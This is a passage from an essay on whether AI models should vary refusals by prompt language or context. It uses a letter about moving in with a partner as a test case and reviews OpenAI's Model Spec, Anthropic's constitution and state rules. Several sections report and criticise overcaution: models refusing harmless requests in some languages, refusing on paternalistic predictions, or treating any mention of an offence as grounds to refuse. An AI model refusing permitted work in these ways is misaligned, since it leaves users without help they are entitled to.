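The result is worse when the harm is serious. If 2% of people thought a model should help a violent man find the wife who had left him, it would help one such man in fifty. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, which would rule out helping the violent man, and they add that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. But the sisters would still be treated differently by chance, since writing the letter and declining to write it both have plenty of support. The developer could remove the randomness by always doing what the 60% want, but that would be a language-tracking policy and would give the 40% no weight.

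### Situations and roles

Another approach bases the variation on the situation instead of the population. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. They argue that the same goes for AI, since what is fitting for an assistant that writes comedy isn't fitting for one that handles customer complaints.

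*Societal and technological progress* (2025), a later paper on the same theory, compares society to a patchwork quilt, in which good stitching holds different patches together. It answers the charge of relativism by arguing that although the content of norms varies, the ways people learn norms, adapt them and settle conflicts can be studied and improved everywhere. The paper's main aim is to stop conflicts from escalating until they tear a diverse society apart.

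The theory gives good support for varying refusals by role. A bank's assistant can decline to write any family letters, whatever the language, without giving anyone reason to feel judged. The theory is less helpful when keeping the peace would mean treating someone unfairly. The family in Surabaya would have less conflict if the daughter stayed at home, or if she moved in and never told them. A norm can prevent quarrels because the people it restricts have given up, so a developer also needs to decide when a conflict is worth having.

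### The letter under each policy

The table applies the three policies to six versions of the request. It assumes that the uniform policy is to help, and that a large majority against sex before marriage is enough for a refusal under the language-tracking policy.

| Request for the letter | Uniform policy | Language-tracking policy | Context policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Dutch, with no other details | Letter | Letter | Letter |
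| In Indonesian, with no other details | Letter | Refusal | Letter |
| In English, from a user who mentions living in Jakarta | Letter | Letter | Letter and legal warning |
| In Indonesian, from a user who mentions living in Rotterdam | Letter | Refusal | Letter |
| In Dutch, to a religious counselling service that leaves such letters to its staff | Letter | Letter | Referral to staff |
| In Indonesian, to the same service | Letter | Refusal | Referral to staff |

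Under the uniform policy, the model helps everyone who asks. The policy will offend some parents, who may feel that a foreign company has taken their child's side, and it doesn't let the counselling service set its own rules. Its most serious risk is that a user in Jakarta sends the letter without knowing about the criminal code. But the policy only determines whether the model helps, so the developer can reduce this risk by having the model warn users in Indonesia about the code.

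The language-tracking policy gets the Jakarta and Rotterdam cases backwards. The user in Jakarta, who could face prison, gets a letter with no warning, while the user in Rotterdam, who faces no legal danger, gets nothing. The policy also does little for the people it is supposed to please, because parents in Surabaya won't know that a model refused their daughter's request. Where opinion changes as fast as it has on divorce in Kenya, a model that refused because of an old poll would be enforcing a norm that the community itself was giving up. The policy does spare religious users from an assistant that treats their majority's morals as irrelevant, but a model can achieve most of that through tone, without refusing.

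The context policy serves the user in Jakarta and the counselling service better, but it depends on models using declared context well. Some models now refuse more often or resort to national stereotypes when given that context.

Users can also make false claims about themselves, so an unverified claim about a user's culture shouldn't change the decision on a request that could get someone killed. A false claim hardly matters for the letter, since someone who falsely claims to live in Jakarta only gets a warning they don't need.

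A model can write the letter and add a note to the user about how the parents may react, which can do more for the family than any of these decisions does. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes habits of conversation that would suit such a note, including scoping and signalling. Scoping means marking a view as partial when it is one of several reasonable ones. Signalling means pointing out a tension between what the user says and other reasonable views or the evidence. The model could say that parents who object to couples living together before marriage may take the news as a rejection of the family, and that the user might want to talk to them before they read the letter.

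The note should be outside the letter, where the user can ignore it, and should state the same condition in every language. If only Indonesian and Arabic speakers got a warning about strict parents, the developer would be reintroducing a mild form of language-tracking, and the warning would miss Dutch speakers with strict Calvinist parents. Some users will find the note patronising, since they know their parents and the model doesn't. The model should leave it out when a user has already described how their parents will react.

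According to the same paper, a model should change its position because of reasons, not pressure. If the user replies that the parents know about the partner and are delighted, the model has a reason to drop the subject. If a user in Jakarta is merely annoyed by the legal warning, the model needn't repeat it but shouldn't take it back, because it is still true.

The counselling service's referral will disappoint a user who wanted the letter that evening. The harm is small if the model explains that the service has chosen not to offer such help, because the user can then ask a different assistant. If the model says that it can't write letters, or that the request is improper, the user may conclude that nobody will help.

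## What do developers and governments require?

Developers in several countries now publish model specifications, documents that describe how they want their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists on how to write one. A specification lets outsiders tell whether a difference in a model's behavior is intended or a fault, but it is weaker evidence of what the model does. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect its specification, partly because no training can cover every situation.

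### OpenAI's rules on localisation

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how the company adapts its models to particular countries. It says that locally relevant AI has to speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". OpenAI allows local versions of its consumer products, such as ChatGPT, to differ in language and tone, but they have to present the same facts and give them the same weight.

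These two commitments are hard to combine. A norm against living together before marriage is not a matter of tone. A model that addressed the parents as *Bapak* and *Ibu* but otherwise gave the same help as in Dutch would reflect Indonesian manners but hardly any Indonesian values. The limit also concerns facts, and a letter about moving in doesn't mainly present facts. The limit therefore doesn't settle whether the model may decline to write the letter.

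OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to an answer. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the root rules at the top, and only OpenAI can set the system rules below them. The instructions of developers (here, the businesses that build on OpenAI's models) rank next, followed by those of users. Guidelines, such as a preference against swearing, have the least authority. OpenAI also places some of its defaults at user level. A model may drop a guideline because of a contextual cue, but only an explicit instruction can change a user-level default. In consumer products, localisation must never override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

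A model can reasonably treat a user's writing in Indonesian as at most a cue to change the form of address, not as an instruction to apply the morals of most Indonesians. Objectivity is one of the user-level defaults. If a user asks whether it is wrong to live together before marriage, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. It should, however, say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults of this kind "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

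Two of OpenAI's examples suggest how this would apply to the letter. One is a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI wants the model to explain why many communities value jirgas and mention human-rights criticisms of them, but not to add that modern courts should replace them. In the other, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model dwells on whether the user can justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, the model should write the letter and keep any opinion about marriage out of it.

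A root rule on fairness seems to support this in every language. The model has to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar situations, so a proof of Pythagoras's theorem should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The rule allows differences that the law or the context requires, and it doesn't mention prompt language. Someone who favours language-tracking could argue that language is relevant context. But the language of a prompt doesn't show whether the user is in Jakarta or Rotterdam, so it is a poor reason to write a letter for one person and refuse to write it for another.

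### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also made following relevant social norms a default for the model.

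The effect of OpenAI's change largely depends on which norms count as relevant. The change is harmless if they are norms such as how to address one's elders, but if they include the majority's view of cohabitation, OpenAI has allowed something close to a policy of matching refusals to the moral norms of each language.

Other parts of the revision make the second reading unlikely. Newsroom America reports that users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer this wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, adds that the model must distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and that an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. A request for the letter is an explicit instruction,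 whereas the idea that an Indonesian speaker would be better off without it is an inference.

OpenAI has also tried to guard against paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about people who might regret a request on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model may point out what the person could have overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, the model could mention how the parents may react, but it could not refuse because it predicts that the user will later wish she had waited.

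The new rules on context also affect what the letter can say. KIberblick gives OpenAI's example of a user who mentioned her pregnancy in an earlier conversation, which the model must not reveal when it drafts a message to her colleagues. A letter telling her parents about the flat ought to leave out the pregnancy too. OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. A woman would have good reason to wonder about that if the model refused her request in Indonesian but wrote a letter for her Dutch flatmate.

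Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. That worry is fair here, because keeping a pregnancy out of a message to colleagues is easy, but working out what "relevant social norms" require is harder when a daughter and her parents disagree about them.

### Versions for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI is testing a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which incorporates the local curriculum and teaching approaches. This is an easy case because a curriculum belongs to a school system, and a Russian-speaking pupil in Tallinn presumably has to pass the same examinations as an Estonian-speaking one. OpenAI's short description of the pilot does not cover moral norms or refusals.

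The version for the United Arab Emirates is more controversial. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working on it with G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials told him it was for the government's own use. He expected it to be fluent in the local dialect and thought it might come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still under discussion in February. Abu Dhabi has since signed four agreements with OpenAI on government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

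A chatbot with a political line doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rule on objectivity. The company's commitments on objectivity and disclosure cover only the products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages organisations that deploy its models to follow them too, but doesn't require it. Other commitments apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI arranges with governments. They rule out helping with violence, persecution or mass surveillance, as well as manipulation and eroding people's participation in civic life. So an assistant for civil servants that favoured the monarchy could comply with the rules, unless OpenAI regarded the favouritism as manipulation.

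The organisation deploying this version would set its restrictions, whatever the norms of the language used, so an Egyptian who wrote to the ordinary ChatGPT in Arabic would not encounter them. OpenAI also intends to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, changing it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

### Why obeying a law differs from following a norm

A law applies to a place, whatever language people use there. It is easy to confuse with a majority norm because either can lead a model to refuse something in one country that it would do in another. Most residents of the UAE are foreigners, and its laws bind an Indian engineer who writes in English as much as a citizen who writes in Arabic. Unlike a majority norm, a law also has a text, a date and an institution that can change it. For example, ten petitioners could ask Indonesia's Constitutional Court to review the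 provisions on cohabitation.

Law and opinion can also differ. Until January 2026, Indonesia's criminal code did not punish unmarried couples for living together, although nearly all the Indonesians in the older Pew survey condemned sex between unmarried adults. A model that followed the code would have written the letter without a legal warning, while one that followed majority opinion would have refused.

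Even now the law gives little reason to refuse, since it doesn't forbid anyone to tell their parents. Mowshowitz dislikes that OpenAI's description of its root rules now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. An overcautious model might conclude that it must not help with a letter that mentions an offence. Warning the user would respect the law just as well and help her more.

Companies have a practical reason to obey even unjust laws, since a government can fine them or block their products. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance gives governments a power that public opinion lacks, because they can pass laws to make ChatGPT avoid a subject. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates the law. The people who most need information about gay rights are probably those the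 law was meant to silence.

China's rules prescribe values as well as banning content. The interim measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and they cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever language people use. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should decline, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, culture and history, so a company can't meet the standard by refusing everything that sounds political.

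These values are the state's, and they don't bind Chinese speakers in Singapore or Taiwan. But a company that trains one model for everybody can extend such restrictions to users abroad, including Dutch users whose parliament never passed the law behind them. This may be why DeepSeek refused censored topics about as often in English as in Chinese.

### What disclosure adds

When a law makes ChatGPT leave something out, OpenAI promises to say so in each response, giving the type of information removed and the reason without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

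DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. A reader who doesn't know about the substitution may take that position for the original text, whereas a reader who sees a notice can look for the missing text elsewhere. Journalists can also collect such notices to work out what a government is suppressing, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep the list of suppressed topics short.

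But if ChatGPT explained an Emirati policy and left out the criticism of it, the answer would be unbalanced even with an honest notice about the omission. OpenAI's assurance that localisation cannot change the balance of facts is too strong, because the Model Spec allows legal requirements to change that balance.

Disclosure also works only when somebody has decided what to omit. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided that GPT-5.2 should refuse some harmless sentences in English but complete them all in Swahili, so there was no rule to disclose. A developer can find such differences only by testing its models in many languages, and the users who are worse off may never learn of them unless the developer publishes the results.

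### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic takes a different approach in Claude's constitution, its description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to help people on their own terms and to be a presence that people of many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome.

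A model that aims to help people on their own terms has good reason to write the letter for the young woman in Surabaya, and equally good reason to help an imam write a sermon against what she is doing. It is less clear what her parents would have reason to welcome. They might resent any help with the letter, or they might be relieved that she told them honestly.

The constitution contains no rule about languages. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that the document describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty but "doesn't specify how these should vary across languages". The company wrote that deciding this would mean understanding and weighing the perspectives of the people who speak those languages. Until then, it relies on what the constitution calls "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". Anthropic had not deliberately chosen the differences its researchers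 measured, such as Claude's greater warmth in Hindi.

Judgement can handle situations that no rule foresaw, and it would be silly to fix in advance how warm an assistant should be in Hindi. But a rule makes refusals easier to challenge. A user who is refused a letter in Indonesian can point to OpenAI's line on localisation and say that ChatGPT has broken it, while a Claude user can complain only that Claude judged badly, which would be hard to prove. "Weighing the perspectives" of a language's speakers could also produce quite different policies, depending on what Anthropic asked them. A majority vote on cohabitation would lead to language-tracking, but asking people how they want a model to treat their own requests might not.

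Anthropic's rules for operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, are more definite. An operator may restrict what Claude does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can seek help elsewhere. The religious counselling service could therefore leave letters to its staff, but it could not have Claude pretend that no such help existed.

### Models built for a community

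Some states would rather have their own model than an adapted American one. Albergotti notes that the UAE has tried for years to develop models that are good at Arabic and reflect its culture and values. Its best-known Arabic model is Jais, while Saudi Arabia has ALLaM and Qatar has Fanar. All three also work in English, and their makers promote them as a better fit for Arabic speakers than foreign models.

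A person who picks Fanar because she wants an assistant with Islamic values shows a preference that she wouldn't show by writing to ChatGPT in Arabic. The assistant can treat that preference as context, even if she then writes in English. Using Fanar is much weaker evidence of her values if her employer chose it, or if no other assistant handles her dialect well. Developers also have to decide which Arabs' values the model should reflect. And a model can refuse many requests, as ALLaM did with sensitive survey questions, without reflecting anyone's values very well.

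Switzerland's public universities developed Apertus. Its developers wrote a charter of principles that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building, and used it to train the model's answers on contested questions. They trained Apertus on text in more than a thousand languages but wrote only one charter, so a Swahili speaker gets an assistant with Swiss ideas about how to handle disagreement. These ideas are fairly modest, and perhaps easier to accept abroad than a ruling on marriage would be. The single charter has not made the model's refusals uniform, though, as the Swiss court tasks showed.

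### Which policy each rule comes closest to

The table classifies the declared rules, which may differ from what the models do.

| Rule or model | What may change a refusal | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Local law and explicit instructions | Uniform, with legal exceptions |
| ChatGPT for Estonian students | Possibly the school setting | Context |
| Planned ChatGPT for the Emirati government | The government's instructions | Context |
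| Claude | Operators' instructions and Claude's judgement of the situation | Context, with the role of language undecided |
| China's rules | Whether the service is offered to the public in mainland China | Uniform within the country |
| Jais, ALLaM and Fanar | The choice of model | Context, if users really have a choice |
| Apertus | Nothing that depends on language | Uniform |

None of these rules requires a model to refuse because of the prompt language alone. The Gulf models come closest in effect. If most Arabic speakers had only one good assistant, and its makers had trained it to follow majority opinion in the Gulf, a Lebanese atheist would face much the same refusals as under a language-tracking policy.

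ChatGPT's legal exceptions don't fit the context policy exactly, because that policy relies on what users or organisations state. A law applies even to users who have stated nothing, so a company that wants to obey it has to work out where they are, for instance from their internet connection. A Dutch tourist could then face Emirati restrictions during a week in Dubai but not after she flies home, even though her language and opinions haven't changed.
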